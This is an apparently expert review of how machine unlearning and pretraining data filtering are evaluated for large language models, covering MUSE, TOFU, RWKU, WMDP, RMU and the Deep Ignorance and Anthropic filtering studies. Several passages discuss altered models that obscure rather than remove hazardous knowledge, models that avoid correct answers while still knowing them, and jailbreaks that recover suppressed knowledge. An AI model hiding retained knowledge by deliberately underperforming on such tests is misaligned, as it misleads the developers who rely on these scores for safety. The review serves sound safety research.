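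Unlearning has reduced the chance of the true answer from 97% to 1%, but the altered model is now further from the reference model because it refuses to answer where the reference model would guess. This matters if the aim is to hide that anyone deleted the data. Someone who only wanted to keep the answer from an attacker would much prefer the altered model to the original, at least until the attacker could retrain it.

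### Matching a reference or staying below a limit

A deletion request therefore calls for a different test from a safety aim. If $K$ is a measure of what a model knows about the subject, the two conditions are

$$|K_{\text{altered}} - K_{\text{reference}}| \le \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad K_{\text{altered}} \le c$$

For deletion, the altered model should be within some tolerance τ of the reference in either direction. A developer worried about biological weapons needs only an upper limit $c$ on the model's knowledge of them, and a separate requirement that the model remain useful for other things. The altered model can have less of this knowledge than the reference model and still meet the developer's standard.

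*MUSE*, a widely used benchmark, contains both kinds of test. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on BBC news articles published after its original training, and another on the Harry Potter books and a fan wiki about them. The reference for each was its base model fine-tuned without the forget set. For the second model, the forget set was only the books.

They test *privacy leakage* with a membership inference attack. The attack gives each document a score for how familiar it looks to the model, and tries to separate the forget set from similar documents that the model never saw. The AUC, a number from 0 to 1, describes how well this works. In their set-up, 0.5 means the attack can't separate the two groups. Near 0 the forget set looks more familiar than the unseen documents, and near 1 it looks stranger. The benchmark compares the AUC with the reference model's:

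$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{altered}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}$$

On the news articles, the reference model had an AUC of 0.47 and the original model had one near 0, which gives the original a leakage of about −100%. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set produced a leakage of +108%, because the model now assigned abnormally low probability to the forgotten articles. A model passes only if it is within 5% of the reference, and Lee and colleagues count both forgetting too much and forgetting too little as privacy failures.

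MUSE scores memorization differently. One measure checks how closely the model completes a forget-set passage when given the start, and another checks how well it answers questions about the content. Lower scores are better on both. Yoon and colleagues point out this mixture of standards, although MUSE does report the reference model's scores for comparison. On the news articles, the reference model scored 20.8 out of 100 for reproducing passages and 33.1 for answering questions. Gradient ascent and NPO scored 0 on both, which Lee and colleagues describe as successfully removing memorization. Both methods also scored 0 on questions about the articles they were meant to keep, so the models were useless for that material.

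Researchers still disagree about what a score below the reference means. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) treats a large drop in ROUGE-L on TOFU's forget set as evidence that the model is less able to reproduce the answers. Its reference models score about 0.40 to 0.44 on the same questions. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* treats very low scores as a bad sign because they mostly come from nonsensical responses. Both readings can be right, since a nonsensical response keeps the answer from the user but also suggests that the method damaged the model's outputs without necessarily removing the knowledge. A score far below the reference can therefore be a useful warning of suppression, even for a developer who doesn't need to match the reference.

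In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well the measures detect knowledge. Using TOFU, they trained 30 models of about a billion parameters each on the forget-set information in various formats, such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and another 30 on similar data without it. A good measure should give higher scores to the models trained on the information. They called this *faithfulness* and reported it as an AUC, where 1 means perfect separation. The truth ratio did best at 0.95, compared with 0.79 for plain ROUGE.

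They then checked whether a measure's result held up after they compressed the weights to 4-bit numbers, or trained the altered model on the forget set again and compared its recovery with the reference model's. The truth ratio did much worse here, scoring 0.43 out of 1 for robustness to retraining. The best measure overall was *extraction strength*, which is based on how little of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. All these tests used facts about invented authors, so they are good evidence about which measures can detect memorized answers, but don't show that the same measures can detect practical knowledge of a dangerous subject.

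Dorna and colleagues' ranking of the unlearning methods again mixed the two standards. It combined a score for forgetting, where higher means less knowledge, with scores for privacy and usefulness. The reference model scored almost perfectly on privacy and usefulness but only 0.31 on forgetting, which brought its combined score down to 0.58. A method that matched it on privacy and usefulness could therefore beat the model meant to be the ideal by forgetting more. Gradient difference scored 0.97 on forgetting but came last, because its behaviour was so unlike the reference model's that it scored 0.003 on privacy. The winner, SimNPO, scored 0.32 on forgetting, almost the same as the reference model.

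Sometimes an unlearning method has to raise a model's accuracy to match the reference. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Llama 3 that correctly answered 65.8% of questions covering 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They trained it further on passages that GPT-4 had written to contain false statements, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. In one version, which mixed in unrelated true facts, accuracy fell to 45.7%. They then tested whether unlearning methods could remove the effect of these passages without being given the correct facts.

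| Model | Accuracy on the facts |
|---|---|
| Before the false passages | 65.8% |
| After the false passages | 45.7% |
| After gradient ascent | 35.3% |
| After KL divergence | 42.0% |
| After NPO | 63.4% |

The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from what they were. Gradient ascent ranks first when methods are judged by how little the model knows, but NPO ranks first by a wide margin when they are judged by closeness to the model before corruption. NPO restored 73% of the answers that the false passages had spoiled, while gradient ascent mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. Rezaei and colleagues note that the correct facts must still have been in the corrupted model, since NPO had no other source for them. They made recovery easier by confining the corruption and the unlearning to the same small set of added weights. Recovery failed when they corrupted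 the model by putting famous people's names into unrelated Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

### When the reference still knows the subject

TOFU's forget set contains nearly all the training data about the chosen authors. In the notation of Triantafillou and colleagues, $S$ and $S^{\text{full}}$ are the same, so the retrained model is also a never-exposed model, and the benchmark can't show what would happen if the two differed. Maini and colleagues reasonably chose this design to imitate the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, and they question what it would mean to forget a former president who appears throughout the training data. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that synthetic benchmarks are deliberately designed so that the forget set matches what the model has memorized,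 which makes tests reproducible but unlike real leaks of personal data.

For the Harry Potter task in MUSE, Lee and colleagues chose a base model whose pretraining data didn't contain the books, though it may have contained reviews and plot summaries. They then trained it on the fan wiki to make the reference model, which scored 28.9 on questions about the books, compared with 59.4 for the original model. Part of the reference model's score probably comes from overlapping words, since the reference model for the news task scored 33.1 on articles it had never seen. But a model trained on a fan wiki certainly knows about Harry Potter. It is therefore a fair standard for a publisher who wants the books deleted, but not for someone who wants all knowledge of Harry Potter removed.

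*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) examined unlearning when other examples carry similar information. Researchers fine-tuned language models on a dataset with many similar entries, unlearned one entry, and tested the models on the rest. In nearly every case, the model still scored higher on similar entries than it had before fine-tuning, so the knowledge remained. In one case, excessive unlearning left the model unable to answer the questions properly.

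*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of knowledge that appears throughout the training data, and does so without a reference model. It asks for the removal of everything a model knows about each of 200 of the most famous people in the world, with instructions such as "Forgetting Stephen King". The developer gets neither a forget set nor a retain set, because finding every source of the knowledge would be very hard. Jin and colleagues suggest having the model write texts about the person and using those as a substitute forget set. But a model can write only what it can recall on request, so this may miss knowledge that other questions would bring out.

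RWKU has 13,131 test questions about the 200 people, more than half of them adversarial, such as role-playing prompts or questions that work backwards from the answer. Fill-in-the-blank and adversarial questions often recovered knowledge that seemed to be gone when the model was asked ordinary questions. Another 11,379 questions test whether the model still knows about related people and things. Lower scores are better on questions about the target person, which is closer to what a safety developer wants than anything in TOFU.

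Without a reference model, nobody knows how low the score should go. A model that had never read about Stephen King could still guess that an American novelist wrote in English. If an altered model scores 20%, it could have kept some knowledge or be guessing well, and the score doesn't show which. WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, has the same problem, and its subject also has no clear boundary. Jin and colleagues chose people as their subject partly because they thought it would be easier to say where knowledge of a person ends.

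### Cheaper references

The substitute for full retraining that takes the least compute is to repeat only the last stage. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that most studies fine-tune a pretrained model on controlled data and then try to unlearn part of it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls a base model fine-tuned on the retain set the "golden standard", whereas *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes its fine-tuned models as proxies, used because the pretraining corpus was unavailable. "Proxy" is the better word because a reference model fine-tuned without material on a virus would still have whatever the base model learned about it from the web. Facts taught in a short final stage may also be easier to remove than facts that a model met repeatedly during pretraining, so success on TOFU may not carry over to pretraining knowledge.

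An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, requires no retraining if the developer has kept one. RESTOR uses the model from before it was trained on the false passages. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses old checkpoints for the unlearning itself, by estimating how particular data changed the weights and subtracting that change. But a checkpoint works as a reference only if all the unwanted material came later in training. Documents on biology are normally spread throughout pretraining, so a checkpoint from before any of them appeared would also lack most of what makes the model useful. It might score low on dangerous questions only because it is bad at answering questions in general.

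Developers can also train small models from scratch with and without the subject, and use the difference to estimate the effect in a large one. This directly measures the effect of leaving the data out of a small model, but a larger model may learn more from a passing mention or infer more from related knowledge. Two models can also score differently when neither has any relevant knowledge. Before fine-tuning on TOFU, the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 on questions about its invented authors, against 0.36 for Llama-2-7B. Those two models differ in more than size, but a developer who used Phi's score as the target for Llama would have set it too high.

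A developer can estimate the retrained model's score on the forget set by testing the existing model on similar text that wasn't in its training data, as *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes. This is reasonable for news articles, where next month's articles can stand in for last month's. For a well-documented virus, it's hard to find new text that is equally easy to predict. A new paper on an obscure virus would be harder for any model to predict, and a new paper on the same virus would repeat facts that the model has already learned.

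## Chance-level accuracy as the target

Researchers who want to remove dangerous knowledge usually don't use a reference model. They give the altered model a multiple-choice test on the subject and aim for the score expected from random guessing, with little change in its scores on other subjects. The most popular test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

### How WMDP stands in for hazardous knowledge

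*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public test for dangerous abilities. Governments and AI companies already had such tests, but they kept them private, and each test covered only a few routes to harm. Publishing questions about making a weapon, with the right answers marked, would help people make one, so Li and colleagues had experts write questions about material close to the dangerous knowledge. The 3,668 four-option questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to produce.

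Some questions cover *precursors*, which a person would need to learn first. For example, research on making existing viruses more dangerous is a precursor to designing new ones. Others cover *neighbours*, such as chemistry that comes close to the most sensitive procedures without including them. The rest cover *components*, such as the part of a malicious program that triggers it. The experts worked out what an attacker would have to do at each stage and wrote questions that might come up in the process. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and two more looked for sensitive information in the biology and chemistry questions.

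Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. They don't claim the reverse, since a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The argument assumes that a model without the neighbouring knowledge also lacks the dangerous knowledge. This is plausible for a model that never learned the subject but less certain for an altered model, because the alteration might affect what the test covers and leave more dangerous knowledge in place. Li and colleagues checked this with a private set of more hazardous biology questions and report that their unlearning method removed that knowledge too.

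### RMU and the fall towards 25%

The stated goal was to lower a model's accuracy on WMDP while preserving its scores on general tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In practice, unlearning came to be judged successful if the WMDP score fell close to the chance level of 25% and the MMLU score stayed close to the original.

Li and colleagues' own method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token and passes to the next layer. RMU adjusts the weights of three consecutive layers to minimize the following quantity, which it computes from the activations of the last of the three:

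$$\mathbb{E}_{t \,\in\, \text{hazardous}}\,\|h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \,\in\, \text{harmless}}\,\|h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t)\|^2$$

Here $h_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(t)$ are the activations for token $t$ before and after the change, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a single meaningless point, which later layers have difficulty processing. The second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. The hazardous text came from biology papers and GitHub code and documents, and the harmless text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues did not use the test questions in RMU because they wanted a method that could remove a whole subject using only a limited sample of it.

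| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB (an earlier method) | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% |

These results were striking in 2024, but the small drop in MMLU hid sharp losses in introductory virology and computer security, though scores for college biology held up. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the Wikipedia text, which wasn't a precise enough guide to what the method should keep. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

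Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge from the altered models. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations picked the right options only slightly more often than chance. They then ran an automated search for a string of characters that would make Yi-34B answer a hazardous question, testing only one question from biology and one from cybersecurity. The search took fewer than 50 steps on the original model, but after 2,500 steps the altered model was still producing gibberish. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU changes only three layers and may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and that it doesn't stop someone with the weights from teaching the model the knowledge again. Yoon and colleagues classify RMU as "obfuscation", meaning it makes a model uninformative on certain inputs without making it behave like a retrained one.

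This target is still used despite these doubts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* measures success by lower WMDP scores with MMLU scores preserved, and presents its method as an improvement over RMU because it scores lower on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU.

### What a score near 25% can show

A model that guesses rarely scores exactly 25%. A corrected version of the biology test, made in 2025, has 868 questions. The standard error of a guesser's score on it is

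$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{868}} \approx 0.0147$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. In 95% of attempts, a guesser would land within 1.96 standard errors of 25%, which is between about 22% and 28%. With only 100 questions, the range would widen to between about 17% and 33%.

Li and colleagues describe RMU's scores as near random, but they are too high for pure guessing. The uncorrected biology test has 1,273 questions, and Zephyr's 31.2% is about five standard errors above 25%. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$, so a score of 31.2% would imply that it can answer about 8% of them without guessing.

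A model can score inside the range and still have some of the knowledge. If it knew 30 of the 868 answers and guessed the rest, it would average 27.6%. Those 30 might be the most useful to an attacker, but the score wouldn't reflect that because the test weights every question equally.

A score well below 22% suggests that the model knows some answers and avoids them, because reliably picking wrong options requires some way of recognizing the right ones. Suppose a model knows 28% of the answers, always picks a wrong option on those questions, and guesses on the others. It would score 18%, nearly five standard errors below chance on the 868-question test. A developer who took 18% as better than 25% would be rewarding a model that still has the knowledge. Avoidance can also produce a score of exactly 25%, for example if a model knew 40% of the answers, gave a quarter of them correctly, picked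 wrong options for the rest, and guessed on all the other questions.

### Guessing from the options

On WMDP's biology questions, a model with no knowledge of the subject can score well above the 25% assumed so far. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They also gave three language models the four options without the question, and the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The most accurate, Llama 3.3 70B, is unlikely to have memorized the test, because its reported training data end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

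O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two corrected subsets. For *robust multiple choice*, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. If the three models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions. A model the researchers had trained on unfiltered text scored 73.3% on the removed questions and 43.2% on the rest.

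The correction is imperfect, because a model can also use real knowledge to pick the correct answer from the options alone. One of the removed questions asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves. The correct option is the longest, but it is also the only accurate description of the enzyme, so a model could have chosen it by length or from knowledge of virology. Some questions with clues like length will also have stayed in the test, because a question was removed only if all three models got it right.

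The other subset uses *cloze scoring*, which never shows the model the list of options. The examiner gives the model the question, calculates how probable it finds each of the four answers separately, and takes the highest as its choice:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \; \frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q)$$

The number of tokens in the answer, $|a|$, corrects for length, as in TOFU's truth ratio. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with the option "Both A and C", which left 1,076. Cloze scoring is harder because the model can't compare the options. It can also underestimate knowledge, since a model may know the right answer but assign a higher probability to a wrong one because it uses more common words.

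The 46% result also affects how to interpret RMU's scores. A model that had lost only its hazardous knowledge might still score well above 25% on the uncorrected test by noticing which option was longest or most carefully worded. Zephyr scored 31.2% after RMU. Such a small model may never have made much use of these clues, or RMU may have disrupted its ability to read the questions at all.

Clues in the wording also make very low scores harder to interpret. A model with no knowledge of biology would score 18% on the uncorrected test if it avoided the longest option and picked at random from the other three. A researcher should check for patterns like this before concluding that a model has retained the knowledge but is avoiding correct answers.

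### Similar scores, different answers

Attackers are more likely to ask a model to explain something than to give it four options. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2027, first released in 2025), Fan, Wang and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with both multiple-choice and open questions. For the open questions, a second model judged whether the correct answer followed from what the first had written. Before unlearning, the model passed on 70% of the open questions.

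The model scored 28% on multiple choice after NPO and 27% after RMU. On open questions, however, it gave the correct information 2% of the time after NPO and 16% after RMU. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have missed this difference. The gap remained when Fan and colleagues scored the open answers with two other judges, which put RMU at 17% and 12%.

NPO isn't necessarily better at removing knowledge, because it also did more damage, scoring 46% on MMLU compared with 60% for RMU. In one example, both altered models chose the same wrong option on a question about the risks of building viruses from their genetic sequence. When asked the question without answer options, the NPO model repeated "@nate" over and over, and the RMU model replied, "it is not the way it is added by someone".

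Fan and colleagues looked at how strongly each model favoured the letters A to D. NPO lowered all four to similar values, so the model's choice among them meant little. RMU left the values closer to the original but changed their order. The two methods reached almost the same score in different ways, and neither is much like the ignorance of a model that never learned the subject.

Multiple-choice tests can also be unfair to methods that teach a model to decline. The test counts whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a model trained to reply "I don't know" cannot give that answer. These methods did worse than the others on multiple choice, but their results on open questions varied widely. Among them, models trained with IDK+AP gave the correct information only 7% of the time, compared with 38% for those trained with ELM.

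### The case for and against 25%

A target of chance-level accuracy requires neither retraining nor a complete list of the documents on the subject that the model was trained on, so a developer can use it on a model whose training data are secret. It also expresses the safety aim directly, as an upper limit on the model's knowledge.

The difficulty is that a model can reach 25% by losing the ability to answer anything sensibly. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, take this approach to its extreme. They specify only what a model should keep, such as medicine, and push its predictions on everything else towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. The model generates text $x$, and training minimizes the average log-probability that it gives to this text:

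$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_u) - T \log V$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution, $p_u$ is the uniform distribution, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Since $T \log V$ is fixed, making the left side smaller brings the model's distribution closer to the uniform one. At the same time, ordinary training on medical instructions preserves the medical knowledge.

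For a small Llama model, this reduced the success rate of one set of *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 52.5% to zero. The model's average score on four medical tests fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%. Its output on other subjects would be incoherent, so Sasaki and colleagues check whether the predictions are close to uniform and, if they are, replace the output with a fixed refusal. They accept that the method suits specialized assistants better than general-purpose ones. A model with uniform predictions should score about 25% on a four-option test in history as well as in virology, so its WMDP score would not be a specific measure of hazardous knowledge.

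For a general-purpose model, 25% may be too low. WMDP's questions are safe to publish because they cover material that is closely related to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous, and Li and colleagues say that a low-skilled person could easily find some of it online. Someone who has studied ordinary biology can rule out some of the wrong options without having read about weapons. A developer who insists on 25% must therefore remove harmless knowledge that helps with the questions, or prevent the model from reasoning with it. Fan and colleagues call failure on the multiple-choice questions necessary but not sufficient for unlearning. If failure means scoring 25%, it isn't necessary either. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on text stripped of hazardous biology scored at chance under cloze scoring but above chance on multiple choice. Requiring an altered model to score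 25% on multiple choice would hold it to a lower score than that of models that had read little or none of the material.

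## Experiments that train models without a dangerous subject

To test how well a model answers questions on a dangerous subject it was not trained on, researchers can remove text on that subject from the corpus and train a model from scratch on the rest. This is *pretraining filtering*, and the result is a *filtered model*. For hazardous knowledge, filtered models are the closest anyone has come to building a never-exposed model, because the search covers the whole corpus rather than a sample of documents. Two teams published such experiments in August 2025. One found that filtering removed a third of a model's above-chance score on WMDP, while the other reported that the score fell nearly to chance.

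### Anthropic's paired models

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data. The researchers tried six kinds of classifier to score how harmful each document looked. The one that needed the least computation measured how densely a document used names from a watch list. One of those that needed the most prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether the document broke a written set of rules. Another compared the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a model specialized in harmful material. If the specialized model predicted a document much better, the document probably contained such material.

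The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless examples by answering science questions from MMLU, and a version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The team scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude with written rules reached 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task reached 0.94. Scanning the entire corpus with Claude would have cost too much, so the team used the smaller model.

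Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Claude. A model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. If so, an F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents is weak evidence about how much harmful text a classifier misses in a real corpus.

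To measure the effect of filtering, researchers trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have scored lower just because it had less training data.

The classifier's threshold determines how much text the filter removes. Chen and colleagues compared several thresholds and highlighted 0.939, at which the filtered model showed no significant loss in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose, code or mathematics. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7±0.4% to 30.8±0.4%. They express this as a relative score:

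$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with filtering} - 25}{\text{accuracy without filtering} - 25} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The numerator is how far the filtered model scored above chance, and the denominator is the same for the unfiltered model. Filtering therefore left two thirds of the above-chance score. That share would be 5.4/9.1, or 59%, if the true accuracies were 30.4% for the filtered model and 34.1% for the unfiltered one, at opposite ends of their error bars. With 31.2% and 33.3%, it would be 6.2/8.3, or 75%. Chen and colleagues picked the threshold after seeing results on these same tests, which may also have made filtering look a little better than it would on a fresh test.

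The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's score above 25%, but it may have kept less of the knowledge. The formula assumes that a model with no knowledge would score exactly 25%, although clues in the wording can raise such a model's score. If these clues added three percentage points to each model's score, real knowledge added 5.7 points for the unfiltered model and 2.8 for the filtered one, so only about half of the knowledge remained after filtering. If the clues added 5.8 points, none of it remained.

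The unfiltered model's score also had little room to fall. At 33.7%, it is far below the 46% that always choosing the longest option earns on WMDP's biology questions. Chen and colleagues describe the model size only as "medium" and don't report how much text the filter removed. The experiment is good evidence that a filter can lower a WMDP score without noticeable damage elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about what knowledge a capable model would still have after the same filtering.

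### The design of Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues gave far more detail in *Deep Ignorance*. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion formed a final stage with a high share of scientific papers, which the researchers included partly so that the unfiltered model would score well on WMDP and leave room for filtering to lower the score. They stopped training once that model passed 50% on the biology questions. Training one model took about five days on 128 specialized processors, and the compute contract for all of them cost $476,000, which helps explain why so few researchers have tried this.

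They built their filter from the collection of papers on hazardous biology that accompanies WMDP. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, and pruning left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral evolution". The filter flagged a document as suspect if it contained at least two of these terms.

The *strong filter* removed every suspect document, which amounted to 8.42% of the web documents (roughly 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage. The *weak filter* did the same to the web documents but gave suspect documents in the final stage a second check. A small classifier estimated how likely each was to be about hazardous biology, and the filter removed those with a probability above about 1%. This reduced the share removed in the final stage to 4.96%. Suspect documents that passed the second check replaced those that failed, so the model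 was still trained on about as much science.

Both filters removed too much by design. Even the weak one discarded a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a question about protecting software from copying, and an article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much narrower filter, which required a probability of 50% and removed only 0.94% of the web documents. The strong filter removed nine times as much, which suggests that most of what it removed was ordinary biology or unrelated to biology. Their table of results omits the model trained with the narrower filter, whose scores would have shown how much this breadth mattered.

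### What the filtered models still knew

The researchers tested every combination of the two filters on the two stages of training. In the table, "keywords" means removing every suspect document, and "both" means using the classifier as a second check. The multiple-choice column covers the corrected set of 868 questions.

| Filter on web documents | Filter on final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
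|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Keywords | Both (weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Both | Both | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Both | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

Under cloze scoring, all four filtered models scored at chance. The test has 1,076 questions, so 95% of random guessers would score between about 22.4% and 27.6%. On multiple choice, all four scored between 34% and 37%, which is six to eight standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing. The differences between the filters are too small to rank them, particularly because each result comes from a single model and another training run might have given a slightly different score.

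Filtering barely reduced general knowledge, with MMLU scores falling by less than two percentage points under every filter. The weak filter even raised the average score on four general tests from 56.05% to 57.88%, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers trained the models on multiple-choice questions, so they are an unreliable sign of improvement.

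Filtering might have removed so many exam questions that the filtered model was worse at taking tests, regardless of what it knew. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 practice questions, after removing any that contained the blocked biology terms. Both models gained about two points on the hazardous biology questions, so the gap between them was almost unchanged. Lack of practice therefore doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

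Some public descriptions of these results are stronger than the table supports. In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues say that their best filters reduced WMDP scores to "near-random chance". Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The cloze scores fit these statements, but the multiple-choice scores don't. A model that scores 35% where guessing gives 25% has some basis for choosing its answers, even if it's only general knowledge of biology or skill at spotting clues in the options.

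O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training. Developers train a small set of added weights so that the model's activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay much the same. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, an unfiltered model with circuit breaking scored lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but slightly higher on cloze questions.

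The circuit-broken model scored lower on multiple-choice questions than the filtered models, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous biology in the corpus and they had been trained on very little of it. A little further training on unrelated text restored its knowledge. A model of this size and training that was really unfamiliar with the subject would score closer to 35% than to 25%.

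### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chen and colleagues report a one-third reduction, and O'Brien and colleagues report a fall to nearly chance. The two results differ much less when both are expressed using the relative score from Anthropic's experiment.

| Experiment and test | Without filtering | With filtering | Share of above-chance score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 67% |
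| Strong filter, all multiple-choice questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 54% |
| Weak filter, all multiple-choice questions | 52.79% | 41.16% | 58% |
| Strong filter, corrected multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 58% |
| Weak filter, corrected multiple choice | 42.97% | 33.99% | 50% |
| Strong filter, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | none |
| Weak filter, cloze | 36.34% | 26.77% | 16% |

In both studies, at least half of the above-chance score on multiple-choice questions survived filtering. Most of the Deep Ignorance results fall just below the 59% to 75% range that the error bars allow for Anthropic's. The largest difference in the table is between question formats within Deep Ignorance. Chen and colleagues didn't use cloze scoring, and their filtered model might also have scored at chance on it.

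A model that sees a list of options can use partial knowledge in several ways to pick the correct answer. For example, the influenza question about an enzyme calls it an "RNA-dependent RNA polymerase". Anyone who knows what a polymerase is can tell from the name that it makes RNA from RNA, and can reject the option that says it works from the host's DNA. Cloze scoring removes this help because it doesn't show the model the list of options.

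A comparison with Google's Gemma-3 4B suggests that the cloze test may miss some knowledge. Gemma beat the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model by 52.4% to 43.2% on the corrected multiple-choice questions, but the two were practically equal on cloze questions, at 36.2% and 36.3%. Gemma may just be better at multiple choice. But if it does know more biology, the cloze test failed to detect it, and a cloze score of 25% is weaker evidence that a filtered model knows nothing.

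The breadth of the filters probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues accepted losing one web document in twelve, along with a good deal of harmless biology, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that left chemistry and biology scores intact. The broader filter very likely removed more knowledge, but the two studies also differ in their corpora, classifiers and models, so the table can't isolate the effect of breadth.

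Finally, the unfiltered models differed in accuracy. Anthropic's scored only 8.7 points above chance, so a one-point error in either accuracy changes the surviving share considerably. The Deep Ignorance model scored 27.8 points above chance on the full set of biology questions, which makes its shares more reliable. But it was weak for its size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scored 72.4% on the same questions after training on far more text. Neither study shows how much knowledge would survive filtering in a model that good.

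### Where the remaining score comes from

A filtered model can still learn about a dangerous subject from documents the filter misses. In tests on labelled documents, the Deep Ignorance keyword list caught about 98% of those on hazardous biology. But most of these documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and the keywords came from the same collection. A lecture transcript or a forum discussion might use none of the listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure how much their filters missed in the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. Their filtered models were therefore probably trained on some documents about the subject, as were Anthropic's.

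The remaining score could come from those missed documents, from passing mentions, from inference, or from flaws in the test. Neither experiment separates these causes. A first step would be to search the filtered corpus for the answers to the questions that a filtered model still gets right. If the answers are there, a better filter could lower the score. Otherwise, the model must be inferring them or guessing well.

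O'Brien and colleagues found a sign that the score can rise without any new facts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous biology papers with false information, and added the rewritten papers to the last stage of a filtered model's training. They hoped the falsehoods would make the truth harder to learn, but the additions often raised the model's scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the model use clues in the questions. Some true statements may have survived the rewriting, but if the researchers are right, a model can score above chance just by being familiar with the vocabulary.

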